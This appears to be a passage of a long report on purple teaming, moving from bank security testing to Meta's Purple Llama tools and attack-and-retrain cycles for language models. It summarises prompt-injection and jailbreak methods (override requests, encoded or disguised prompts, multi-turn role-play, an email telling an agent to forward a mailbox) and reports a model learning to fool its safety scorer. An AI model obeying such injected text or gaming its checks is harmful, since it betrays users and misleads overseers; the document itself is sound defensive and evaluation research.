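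The ECB suggests revisiting attacks that the blue team missed on the live systems and identifying why each was missed. An attack may have left no trace in the logs, or a trace that nobody recognised as malicious. It may have raised an alert that an analyst dismissed. The defenders may also have responded ineffectively, or blocked the attacker's route too late. SCYTHE's metrics cover largely the same failures, but a covert test measures the later ones more fairly because the analyst who dismissed the alert did not know that anyone was watching.

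Neither the European rules for a test's closing phase nor those for the remediation plan require anyone to repeat the attack once repairs are in place. The law defines purple teaming as "a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team", and a discussion around a table can meet the ECB's requirement for the exercise. The firm then writes the remediation plan, which must give the cause of each failure, the proposed repair, the staff responsible and the expected completion date. The supervisor may follow up on the plan, but the next full test could be three years away, so a firm that wants to know whether its repairs work has to arrange its own retests.

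The reverse order, which Orchilles recommends on the SANS website, suits companies that are setting up a red team and may have little detection to test. The ECB designed its tests for important firms whose defences are already fairly mature. SCYTHE's framework allows for both orders, since the possible goals it lists for an exercise include preparing for a covert test and replaying one afterwards.

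### Figures from companies that sell testing

Most of the available numbers come from businesses that profit when customers test more. *The Purple Perspective 2026*, a report by a consultancy that sells purple teaming (Security Risk Advisors, 2026), draws on more than 160 exercises and more than 8,300 tests, or about 50 per exercise. The company's announcement of the report gives figures for four kinds of attack. Pass-the-ticket means reusing a stolen login token. The last row covers an intruder who controls a machine through what looks like ordinary encrypted web traffic. The final column is calculated from the other two, assuming that every attack that raised an alert was also logged.

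| Attack | Logged | Raised an alert | Alerts as a share of logged attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-the-ticket | 42% | 16% | 38% |
| Bulk downloads from SharePoint | 70% | 24% | 34% |
| Scheduled task to keep access | 66% | 27% | 41% |
| Control over encrypted web traffic | 47% | 10% | 21% |

The customers recorded far more than they noticed. For SharePoint, a Microsoft system for storing shared documents, the company blames a division between departments, where compliance staff collect the records but security staff don't use them. If that is right, the problem is easy to fix, because the evidence already exists. But not every missing alert is a mistake. Employees download many files at once for good reasons and software schedules tasks all the time, so a company that raised an alert for every instance would overwhelm its analysts.

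Security Risk Advisors also found that organisations running two to four purple team exercises a year did significantly better, and it considers frequency more important than industry or budget. This is the closest thing to evidence that purple teaming works, but it is weak. An organisation that pays for four exercises a year probably takes security more seriously in other ways too. It may also be tested on the same techniques repeatedly and improve mainly on those. Even if the exercises caused the improvement, these organisations had both more tests and more joint work, and it is unclear from the comparison which helped.

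Picus, which sells software that runs simulated attacks automatically, has far more data. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) summarises results from more than 338 million simulations in Picus customers' systems between January and June 2026. On average, the customers' tools logged 58% of the simulated attacks, up from 54% a year earlier, but only 14% raised a useful alert, the same as in 2025. The alert figure was 12% in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*.

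These simulations show how much there is for purple teaming to improve, but they don't measure it directly because they were not joint exercises. Logging improved in 2026 but alerting did not, as would happen in the invented example if the company connected its Linux servers but wrote no rules for them. Log collection problems caused 50% of rule failures in 2025 and 41% in 2026, while performance problems rose from 24% to 49%. A blue team that only buys more logging will therefore leave a growing share of failures unfixed.

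The same data show why exercises concentrate on what happens after a break-in. Underhill reports that the customers' defences blocked 69% of simulated attacks overall but only 37% of those that began from a valid login. They stopped about 90% of attempts to move to another machine by starting a service on it, a conspicuous method, but only about 10% of attempts to look around and collect files. An intruder reading documents does little that an employee would not, so prevention often fails and defenders have to rely on detection.

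The two companies used different methods on different customers, and both found a wide gap between what organisations log and what they notice, which makes the gap believable. The exact percentages are less reliable because each company chose the attacks and tested only its own customers. The 338 million simulations also make the Picus figures look more reliable than they are, because repeating the same attack a thousand times in one company reveals little about any other.

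mnemonic offers experience without figures. When it left the blue team out of the planning, the defenders became stressed and confused, and the exercise turned into a red team test. It came to prefer announced exercises, which took less effort to organise because nobody had to keep a secret. It also gave up on a more appealing idea. At first its staff wrote elaborate stories that imitated a complete real attack, and these alarmed the executives who read the summaries. But the individual tests hardly depended on one another, and looking back the company called them "a haphazard collection of attack techniques". Once it had automated the tests, it spent a few days preparing an exercise and no longer took up days of the customer's staff time.

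The admission about the stories is more convincing than the company's general claim that its exercises are effective, because a seller gains little by inventing such an admission. Some of the other lessons suit the company's business. Automated, announced exercises are cheaper to deliver to many customers. mnemonic also often acts as both red and blue team for the same client, so it is testing its own monitoring service and has good reason to improve it but little reason to publish bad results. Automation also removes some of the contact between attackers and defenders that was supposed to be the purpose of the exercise.

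SCYTHE's *The CISOs Guide to Purple Teaming* claims that regular purple teaming cuts threat response times by 40%. The company doesn't explain how it got the figure or say whose response times it compared, over what period and against what, so buyers have no good basis for relying on it.

### Academic work and the missing comparison

*MEGA-PT* (2024) models purple teaming as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds after seeing it. In simplified notation, the defender chooses a defence *d* that maximises *U*(*a*\*(*d*), *d*), where *U* is the defender's payoff and *a*\*(*d*) is the attacker's best attack against *d*. Because *a*\* depends on *d*, each repair can change which attack the defender should worry about. A company that blocks PsExec perfectly has gained little if intruders can use winexe just as easily. This gives a precise reason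 for varying the retest. However, the model assumes that the defender can work out the attacker's best reply, whereas a real red team finds some good attacks and can't know whether it has found the best one.

*Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (2023) scores defenders in a cyber range, a simulated network for training. The method represents the red team's attack and the blue team's response as separate graphs and compares them. It scores defenders separately on recognising the attack techniques, knowing how to respond, and carrying out the response. These scores would measure outcomes better than a count of alerts, because defenders who identify an attack correctly can still fail to stop it. The study did not compare blue teams that worked with their attackers to those that did not.

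No known controlled study separates the effect of joint work from the effect of testing more often. The distinction matters to anyone paying for an exercise, because automated simulations are cheap to repeat, while a joint exercise takes attackers, analysts and investigators away from their normal work for days. If most of the benefit comes from running attacks and fixing what they reveal, an organisation could buy simulation software and send its analysts the results. But the software will not replace a joint exercise if most of the benefit comes from the attacker explaining a method and the defender explaining why the alert never appeared.

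An experiment could settle much of this. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes an exercise with 40 participants in which the red team followed a fixed script so that every blue team faced an equal load. Researchers could use the same design and randomly assign the blue teams to two groups. Both groups would face the same attacks the same number of times and have equal time for repairs, but one would work alongside the red team and the other would receive written results. Some weeks later, both would face an unannounced attack using procedures they had not practised. The difference in how many procedures each group caught, and how quickly, would estimate what the joint work added.

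Commercial exercises are a poor substitute for such an experiment. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* cites a study of the security testing business which found that unclear agreements about what to test and deliver make engagements hard to compare. Even a company with results from thousands of exercises would struggle to get the answer from them, and it has little commercial reason to try.

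## Meta's Purple Llama: the borrowed name, the tests and the filters

Before Meta announced Purple Llama, researchers had twice borrowed the colour names of security teams for machine learning.

### Colour teams and violet teaming

*Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) adapts a colour wheel from the security field. A yellow team builds the model, a red team attacks it, and a blue team works out defences for the yellow team to add. Mixed colours stand for shared work. An orange team teaches the builders what attackers do, a green team builds proven defences into the data and the design, and a purple team turns the red team's attacks into defences. One person can belong to several teams.

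Suppose the red team finds that small changes to a photograph make an image classifier mislabel it. The purple team would add this attack to a standard set, and the green team would use the set to develop protections. If a protection made the classifier miss its performance targets, the weakness would remain and go to a review board as a known risk. Kalin and colleagues also noted that a security patch for a model "may look a lot like a new model". Adding a detection rule to a network leaves the other rules unchanged, but retraining can change any of a model's answers, so the team has to repeat the old attacks as well as the new one. The paper is a proposal and does not describe any company that had tried it.

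Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had been on the red team for OpenAI's GPT-4, proposed "violet teaming" soon after the model's release in March 2023. He explained the idea in the Marketplace interview *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023). Red and blue teams protect the system, but a language model can also damage things outside it, such as public trust. Ovadya wanted to defend the institutions that a model might harm, using the same technology where possible. For example, a tool could read large amounts of text to work out whether somebody was using a model for fraud. Developers of such tools would need access to the model before its public release.

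In violet teaming, much of the repair therefore happens outside the model, perhaps at a bank that has never dealt with the developer. In August 2023, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* adopted the term for an approach that considers the benefit to society during design, alongside the attacks and defences. Used this way, violet teaming is closer to a design principle than to an exercise. Meta's announcement four months later mentions neither violet teaming nor the 2021 colour teams.

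### The announcement of 7 December 2023

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight language models, which people had downloaded more than 100 million times by the end of 2023. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced an "umbrella project" that would gradually collect safety tools for developers who build with such models. The project launched with CyberSecEval, a set of tests for cybersecurity risks, and Llama Guard, a guard model. Meta promised more tools "in the near future", under licences that would allow research and commercial use.

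Meta explained the name in one short paragraph, headed "Why purple?". It wrote that developers need to take "both attack (red team) and defensive (blue team) postures", and described purple teaming as "a collaborative approach to evaluating and mitigating potential risks". It concluded that its investment in the project would be comprehensive. Its definition of purple teaming is accurate but leaves out the retest.

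The rest of the announcement suggests a different kind of collaboration, between companies. Meta named 20 partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Nvidia, and had worked with the organisers of public model comparisons to include its tests in them. It hoped that shared tools would become standard and "level the playing field" for developers. This goal is sensible, since a small company cannot easily write a thousand test prompts or train its own filter, but it could be fully met without attackers and defenders talking to each other.

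Meta also believed the tools would make models suggest insecure code less often and give less help to attackers. A test can do neither unless somebody acts on the result. In SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces Purple Llama initiative to promote responsible and safe generative AI* (2023), Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, called the release a good first step but wanted "a lot more". He thought the permissive licence answered the biggest complaint about Meta's original LLaMA model.

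### Testing for insecure code

The first half of CyberSecEval measures how often a model writes code with known security weaknesses. Programmers accept a lot of code from models, so a weakness that a model often repeats can spread into many products. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) bases these tests on the Insecure Code Detector, a program that inspects code without running it. The detector uses 189 rules to find 50 kinds of insecure practice in eight programming languages.

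The detector first searches open-source software for risky code written by human programmers. A typical example is a call to strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space set aside for it. If the text overflows that space, an attacker can sometimes take over the program. Each risky line becomes a test in one of two ways. In an autocomplete test, the model receives the ten lines before the risky one and continues from there. In an instruction test, another language model turns the surrounding code into a request in plain English, and the model under test writes the code from scratch. The score is the share of tests in which the detector finds nothing insecure in the model's code.

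To check the detector, the researchers labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per language by hand. When the detector flagged code as insecure, it was right 96% of the time (its precision), and it found 79% of the insecure code (its recall). They then tested seven models from three families, Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama and OpenAI's GPT. On average, the detector flagged the models' code as insecure in 30% of tests. Because it misses more insecure code than it wrongly flags, the true figure would be nearer 36% if its error rates held throughout (0.30 × 0.96 ÷ 0.79). Neither figure measures how often the models write insecure code in ordinary use, because every test starts from a point in the code where a human had already made a mistake.

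Bhatt and colleagues found that models that were better at coding wrote more insecure code. They suggested that a better model learns more from its training data, including the insecure practices. Part of the effect may come from how they measured coding skill. They scored each completion by its similarity to the original human code, which contained the insecure practice, so a model that closely reproduced the original would score well on quality and fail on security. The pattern also had at least one exception, Code Llama's 34-billion-parameter version. They called it the most capable coding model they tested, but it failed 25% of the tests, less than the average.

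### Testing for help with cyberattacks

The second half of CyberSecEval asks models to help with attacks. Security professionals at Meta wrote fragments of sentences, which a program joined in every possible combination. One fragment might introduce the speaker ("As a security analyst"), the next ask for code, and the last name an attacker's action, such as scanning a network for open services. A Llama model then rewrote the sentences to vary them. The final set had 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories from ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' behaviour that purple teams also use.

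Each model answers every prompt three times. A text search checks each answer for refusal phrases. If it finds none, one Llama model writes out what the answer could mean for a cyberattack, and a Code Llama model judges whether the answer would really help an attacker. The score is the share of answers judged helpful. When the researchers checked 465 answers by hand, the method had a precision of 94% and a recall of 84%. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, points out that the paper gives no figure for how well human judges agreed. This matters because "helpful to an attacker" is partly a matter of opinion.

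The seven models helped with slightly more than half of the requests (the paper gives both 52% and 53%). Code Llama helped more often than Llama 2, possibly because it had received less safety training or was better at writing the code. The paper contradicts itself on ambiguous requests. One listed finding is that models refused more often when a request could have an innocent purpose. The discussion of results by category describes the opposite pattern, with models refusing most often when asked to hide an intruder or run an attacker's code, and helping more with network scans.

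The ambiguity is a weakness of the test. Bhatt and colleagues set out to use openly malicious requests, but in some of their prompt fragments the speaker claims to be a security tester or asks for a "benign example". An authorised red team member might send the same prompt, and a model that refused it would score better but be less useful to people defending networks. Nobody ran the code, so a harmful score also does not show that it works. Nor did anyone check whether the answers to several prompts would add up to a complete attack.

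The second version, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), partly dealt with the ambiguity by adding harmless security questions that sound suspicious and measuring the share of them that a model refuses, called the false refusal rate. Many models answered most of the harmless questions while still refusing most of the harmful ones.

### Llama Guard

For the defensive half, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, turned the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, into a classifier. They wrote policies for six categories:

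- violence and hate
- sexual content
- guns and illegal weapons
- regulated or controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm
- criminal planning

Llama Guard's input consists of a task, a numbered list of these categories with their descriptions, the conversation and instructions for formatting its output. The task specifies whether to classify the user's words or the model's. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on a second line. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's question is safe, but the assistant's reply falls under criminal planning and is therefore unsafe.

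Because the categories are part of the input, a deployer can change them without retraining the model. A pharmacy, for instance, could drop the category for controlled substances from its chatbot's list. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories listed in the input.

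The requests in the training examples came from a harmlessness dataset by the AI company Anthropic. An internal Llama model wrote answers, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team labelled each request and answer. Meta used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs for training and the rest for testing. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 requests and suicide and self-harm for only 89, so the test results for self-harm are based on about two dozen requests.

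Llama Guard scores each text, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which texts are blocked. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. The paper summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The table compares Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a service for finding abusive comments.

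| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, requests | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's, requests | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, requests | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard had an advantage in the first two rows because it had trained on the same policy and the same annotators' labels. OpenAI's service had no category for illegal weapons and scored 0.035 on those requests. The third row is stronger evidence for Llama Guard, which nearly matched OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own data and overtook it (0.872) when the researchers put a few examples into Llama Guard's prompt. Every filter did much worse on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations between people and chatbots. Scores on this measure fall when harmful requests are rarer, which may explain some of the drop.

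### What happens when harmful requests are rare

Almost half of the requests in Meta's dataset were harmful. The share is usually far lower in a real product, so a flagged request is less likely to be harmful. For example, a hypothetical service might receive 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
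|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Let through | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter reduces the share of harmful requests from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800 among those it lets through. But only 900 of its 20,880 flags are correct, or about 4%. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*. For half of its flags to be correct, this filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, less than a twentieth of its current rate.

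If the service blocks every flagged request, it turns away nearly 20,000 harmless requests to stop 900 harmful ones. If people review the flags at one minute each, the work takes 348 hours. A second check with the same error rates, run on the flagged requests, would still flag 810 of the harmful ones but only about 400 of the harmless ones, so about two thirds of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both were trained on similar data.

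Llama Guard's measured error rates are worse than the invented ones. At the standard setting, Inan and colleagues report a precision of 88% and a recall of 86% on requests. Given the mix of harmful and harmless requests in their dataset, this implies that Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. The 2025 version, Llama Guard 4, has the same false positive rate in English and a recall of 69%, according to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Meta used different test data, so the lower recall does not mean that the filter got worse. In the invented service, either version would raise more than 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. A real deployer would probably do better, because ordinary requests for recipes and spreadsheets are easier to recognise as harmless than the test prompts, but it can only find out by running the filter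 on its own traffic.

### Whether either half tested the other

In the first release, the tests and the filter were evaluated separately. Bhatt and colleagues ran CyberSecEval on seven language models without a guard model in front of them. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on their own labelled requests and on those from OpenAI and ToxicChat, but used nothing from CyberSecEval. The tests and the filter also did not cover the same dangers. Insecure code falls into none of Llama Guard's six categories. A request for help with hacking might count as criminal planning, which includes miscellaneous crimes, but the only examples in that category's description are arson, kidnapping and theft.

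Neither paper reports using the tests on the filter, although this would have been easy. Somebody could have sent the 1,000 cyberattack prompts to Llama Guard, counted how many it flagged, added a sentence about hacking to the category's description and sent the prompts again. With a set of harmless security questions to measure false alarms, this would have been a small purple team exercise, with an attack, a visible result, a repair and a retest.

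Meta did involve red teams in building Llama Guard, but in other roles. The in-house team labelled the training data, which Inan and colleagues stress was separate from the team's attacks on Meta's production models. Outside contractors also attacked Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues discuss this work in connection with the danger that someone might use the filter to generate harmful text, since it is itself a language model. They don't describe the contractors trying to get a harmful request past the filter.

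Purple Llama's nearest equivalent in ordinary security would be a library of attack scripts and a detection product sold by the same vendor. Both are useful, and a customer could build a purple-team exercise around them, but it would still have to choose an adversary, run the attacks against its own product and decide who will make the repairs.

A fixed set of prompts makes it easy to repeat an attack exactly after a repair, but it cannot supply the varied attacks that should follow. CyberSecEval sends each prompt three times and does not adapt it to the model's answers. A real attacker who gets a refusal rephrases the request, splits it into innocent-looking parts or tries another language. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are in English and limited to one exchange, and that disguised requests might succeed where open ones fail.

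Because the prompts are public, a developer can also train a model to refuse exactly those 1,000. This would improve the score but might not protect against other prompts. A blue team makes the same mistake when it writes an alert that recognises only Microsoft's copy of PsExec. For the coding tests, Bhatt and colleagues recorded where each example came from so that developers could keep it out of the training data, but this relies on developers wanting an honest result.

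### Prompt injection and the later releases

The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) criticised Purple Llama for largely leaving out prompt injection. He found it mentioned only once, in the responsible use guide that accompanied the tools. The guide described it as an attempt "to circumvent content restrictions", which describes a jailbreak. Willison considered both of CyberSecEval's subjects far less important than prompt injection. He guessed that Meta had said so little about it because its researchers, like everyone else, did not know how to fix it.

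Meta's researchers largely confirmed this. The Llama Guard paper, dated five days after Willison's note, warns that prompt injection might alter or bypass the filter itself. In April 2024, Bhatt and colleagues added prompt injection to CyberSecEval 2 and called it largely unsolved. In one test, they give a model a secret key and tell it not to reveal the key. They then send a message asking the model to forget its earlier instructions and reveal it, and a second model checks whether the key appears in the answer. The tests cover 15 methods, such as writing the request in Morse code, burying it in other information or claiming to be the system's administrator. Between 26% and 41% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

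These attacks were also a fixed set. Bhatt and colleagues left out attacks that develop over several messages and attacks that a program improves by trial and error. They reasoned that models already failed the simple tests often enough for the results to measure progress. That was reasonable in 2024, but the test becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that resists all 15 methods may still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

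In August 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) brought the two halves of the project together by testing models with and without Meta's published protections. It found that the protections measurably reduced several of the risks, both for Llama 3 and for other companies' models. The first release lacked this comparison. It supplies two of the steps of a purple-team exercise, because the same attacks are run before and after a change in the defence.

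In April 2025, Meta released tools meant to address Willison's complaint. By then companies were using language models as agents, which act on a user's behalf by reading websites, sending messages or changing software. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines three protections for these agents. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks incoming text for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Agent Alignment Checks, which the researchers called experimental, uses a language model to check the agent's written reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. CodeShield inspects the code that the agent writes.

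Suppose an assistant is summarising email and opens a message from a stranger telling it to forward the whole mailbox. PromptGuard might detect the instruction at that point. If clever wording got the instruction past PromptGuard, the alignment check could still catch the assistant planning to send email, which the user never asked it to do. An attack would have to get past both checks, but Chennabasappa and colleagues still describe their system as a last layer of defence and acknowledge that no method is certain to work.

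LlamaFirewall also lets developers add their own checks by writing a search pattern or an instruction to a language model. This is the closest Purple Llama comes to letting a blue team adjust its rules during an exercise. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products, so its staff can adjust rules this way. The paper's abstract claims better results than earlier methods but does not describe joint exercises between attackers and the people who maintain the rules.

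Like the Insecure Code Detector, CodeShield looks for insecure patterns without running the code. If a developer used the same rules to block insecure code and to score what remained, the product would get a perfect score no matter how much the rules missed. Testing the filter would require a different set of rules or human reviewers.

Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) announced LlamaFirewall, CyberSecEval 4 and Llama Guard 4, which also checks images. The new tests in CyberSecEval 4 measure how well AI can do a defender's work. AutoPatchBench tests whether a system can repair software vulnerabilities. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), which Meta developed with the security company CrowdStrike, tests whether a model can analyse malicious software and draw conclusions from threat intelligence. The models of 2025 scored far below the maximum, and extra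 reasoning time helped them less than it did in mathematics or programming. These tests brought the blue team's skills into the project, but they measure how well a model might help defenders protect a company's network, not how to protect the model itself.

### The project in late 2026

Purple Llama still exists, though there is little sign of recent work on it. Its largest known release was in April 2025, and the last known addition is the CyberSOCEval paper, which the researchers revised that November. The tools have also appeared on a Meta page titled *Llama Protections*. In June 2026, the project's code was still publicly available on GitHub. Meta had by then archived its Llama 3 and Code Llama projects there, which made them read-only, but it had left Purple Llama open to changes, whether or not anyone was making them.

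The larger change was in the models the tools were supposed to protect. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first of a new family of models, but Meta did not release its weights. *Life After Llama*, an article on the launch, called this a turn away from the open-weight strategy. But in August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), it was the company's first open release in more than a year, and Meta had trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models.

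A much bigger release followed on 15 October, when Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and can run at home on two high-end Apple desktop computers. With it, Meta is again publishing the weights of very large models. Meta calls it the open-weight version of Muse Spark but does not say how it compares with Muse Spark 1.2, the model it offers as a service, so it is unclear whether outsiders get Meta's best model. The licence is also narrower than Purple Llama's permissive terms and limits commercial use.

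In 2023, Meta advised developers to check all of a model's inputs and outputs, and supplied a filter for doing so. Its announcement of Muse Spark Open instead cites additional safety training, which Meta gave the model because open weights carry their own risks, and tests against the company's own release thresholds. The announcement names no guard model. A deployer can still put Llama Guard 4 in front of Muse Spark Open, since a guard model only needs to read the text. But Meta made that filter by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, which belongs to a family Meta has since replaced, and no known version of Llama Guard is based on a Muse model.

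## Attack-and-fix cycles in model training and hosted products

A month before Meta announced Purple Llama, another group at the company published *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which describes four rounds of attacking a language model and retraining it. Purple Llama's first release lacked this kind of loop. Other developers have since built similar cycles into safety training and their hosted products. These cycles are the closest equivalent in generative AI to the loop of a purple team exercise.

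### One cycle, step by step

The developer first decides what counts as a failure. For example, a chatbot might give instructions for making a weapon, or an agent might forward private files to a stranger. An attacker then writes prompts meant to cause that failure. The attacker can be a person, but in most recent work it is another language model, which costs less and can produce thousands of prompts.

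The target model's answers are the telemetry. For an agent, the record also includes the tools it used and sometimes the reasoning it wrote before acting. A developer testing its own model can record everything, whereas network defenders often discover that an attack was not logged. The hard part is telling which of many thousands of answers are failures.

Developers usually use an automatic judge to decide which answers are harmful. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) describes the common types. A list of forbidden words is easy to control but misses harmful answers that use other words. A trained classifier does better but struggles with kinds of harm missing from its training data. A language model instructed to act as judge needs little preparation and handles more varied answers. With all three types, the judge's mistakes affect the fix as well as the score,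 because the judge selects the model's training data.

Developers usually fix a weakness with more safety training, in which they pair the attack prompts with good answers, such as a refusal or help with the harmless part of a request. They can also train a guard model on the attacks, write a filter rule or change the instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

To retest the updated model, the developer repeats the old attacks and lets the attacker look for new ones. The developer also needs to send harmless requests, because retraining may have worsened answers that were previously fine.

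### MART, Phi-3 and adversarial defender training

Ge and colleagues started from an early LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. They had trained it to follow instructions but had not trained it to refuse harmful ones. They also had about 2,400 human-written attack prompts, some of which they kept for testing. One copy of the model became the attacker and another the target. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on the prompts that had worked in the previous round, and the target answered them. Two scoring models rated each answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers went into the attacker's training data, and answers that scored well on both measures went into the target's.

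The target therefore learned mostly from attacks it had already handled well, which is an odd way to repair a weakness. In the first round, it also gave too few good answers to train on. The researchers got more by adding a warning about unsafe requests before the prompts, then trained the model to give the same careful answers without the warning.

The table shows how often the target gave unsafe answers, according to the safety scoring model.

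| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's test set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The last row is the most useful. The target improved on the fixed test sets in every round, but the attacker was also learning, and its new prompts worked slightly better in the second round than in the first. A developer who looked only at the fixed sets would have thought the model much safer against an adaptive attacker than it was. By the fourth round, about nine in ten of the new prompts failed, which left too little material for another round. Ge and colleagues stopped there and suggested that further progress would need outside red teams or other kinds of attack.

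They had also used the same safety model to select the training data and to measure the result. By that measure, unsafe answers on Meta's test set fell by 84.7%. When people checked the answers, the unsafe rate fell by a little over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The target model had partly learned to write answers that the safety model scored as safe but that were not. It also became 3% to 4% less helpful on Meta's own test of ordinary questions.

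Microsoft kept people involved in testing its small open-weight Phi-3 models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a five-stage "break-fix" cycle. One team collects safety data, trains the model on it and runs standard tests to choose the best version. A separate red team then attacks that version, and its findings determine what data the first team collects next. The red team imitated both an ordinary user who asks directly for harmful content and a more determined one who uses published jailbreaks or builds up to the request over several messages. It used software to automate much of this testing but checked the automatic scores by hand.

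After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft measured this on prompts from its red team, whose findings had guided the repairs, so the figure is closer to a repeat of the same test than to a test against new attacks. Results from the later Phi-3.5 suggest how much this matters. The model refused most direct requests and common jailbreaks in all four languages the red team tried, but in each language a role-playing game spread over several messages still got it to produce violent content, hate speech and fake news.

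*Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker and a defender that are small add-ons to the same base model, with a separate model judging their conversations. The researchers first tried GPT-4 as the judge, but it kept refusing to assess the material. They train the attacker on pairs of prompts with the same aim, one that drew an unsafe answer and one that did not, to make prompts like the successful one more likely. The defender learns to predict both the judge's verdict on an answer and its explanation of what was wrong. Of these early designs, this comes closest to a red team member telling the defenders why an attack worked.

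The defender's protection carried over to two other sets of attacks, but it weakened as conversations grew longer unless the model also checked its own answers. It was also less reliable on subjects that need knowledge of the physical world or careful moral reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that learning to recognise unsafe answers helped preserve the quality of the model's other writing.

### Training attacker and defender together

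These early designs work in batches, so the attacker faces a fixed model in each round. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which updates both sides continuously. A single model plays attacker and defender in turn. The attacker receives a simple request, which is harmful half the time, and disguises it. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The attacker scores if the answer is harmful or if it tricks the defender into refusing a harmless request. Without the second condition, the defender could win by refusing everything.

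The design has a mathematical motivation. The judge scores each answer from −1 to 1, with harmful answers below 0. The attacker chooses prompts to minimise the average score, and the defender chooses answers to maximise it. Suppose they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could always refuse, which scores 0, so its average at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt led to a score below 0, the attacker would do better by switching to it, so at equilibrium no prompt can lead to such a score. The proof is sound, but it covers only answers the judge scores as harmful, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

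The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model: the original, one trained on a fixed set of attacks, and one trained by self-play. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak are public collections of disguised requests.

| Result | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
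| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play clearly worked better than training on fixed attacks, though the model handled harmless requests slightly worse. Adaptive attacks were harder to stop. A program that rewrites its prompt after each failure succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%, and one that plans an attack across several messages still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

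Other groups use similar designs with separate models as attacker and defender. In *MAGIC*, the attacker learns to rewrite requests deceptively while the defender learns to recognise them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports that its defender became both more helpful and harder to attack, and that its attacker was good enough to use against other models.

### OpenAI's browser agent and GPT-Red

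A company that hosts its model can run the whole cycle on a product in daily use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. A prompt injection on any page or in any email could misdirect the agent.

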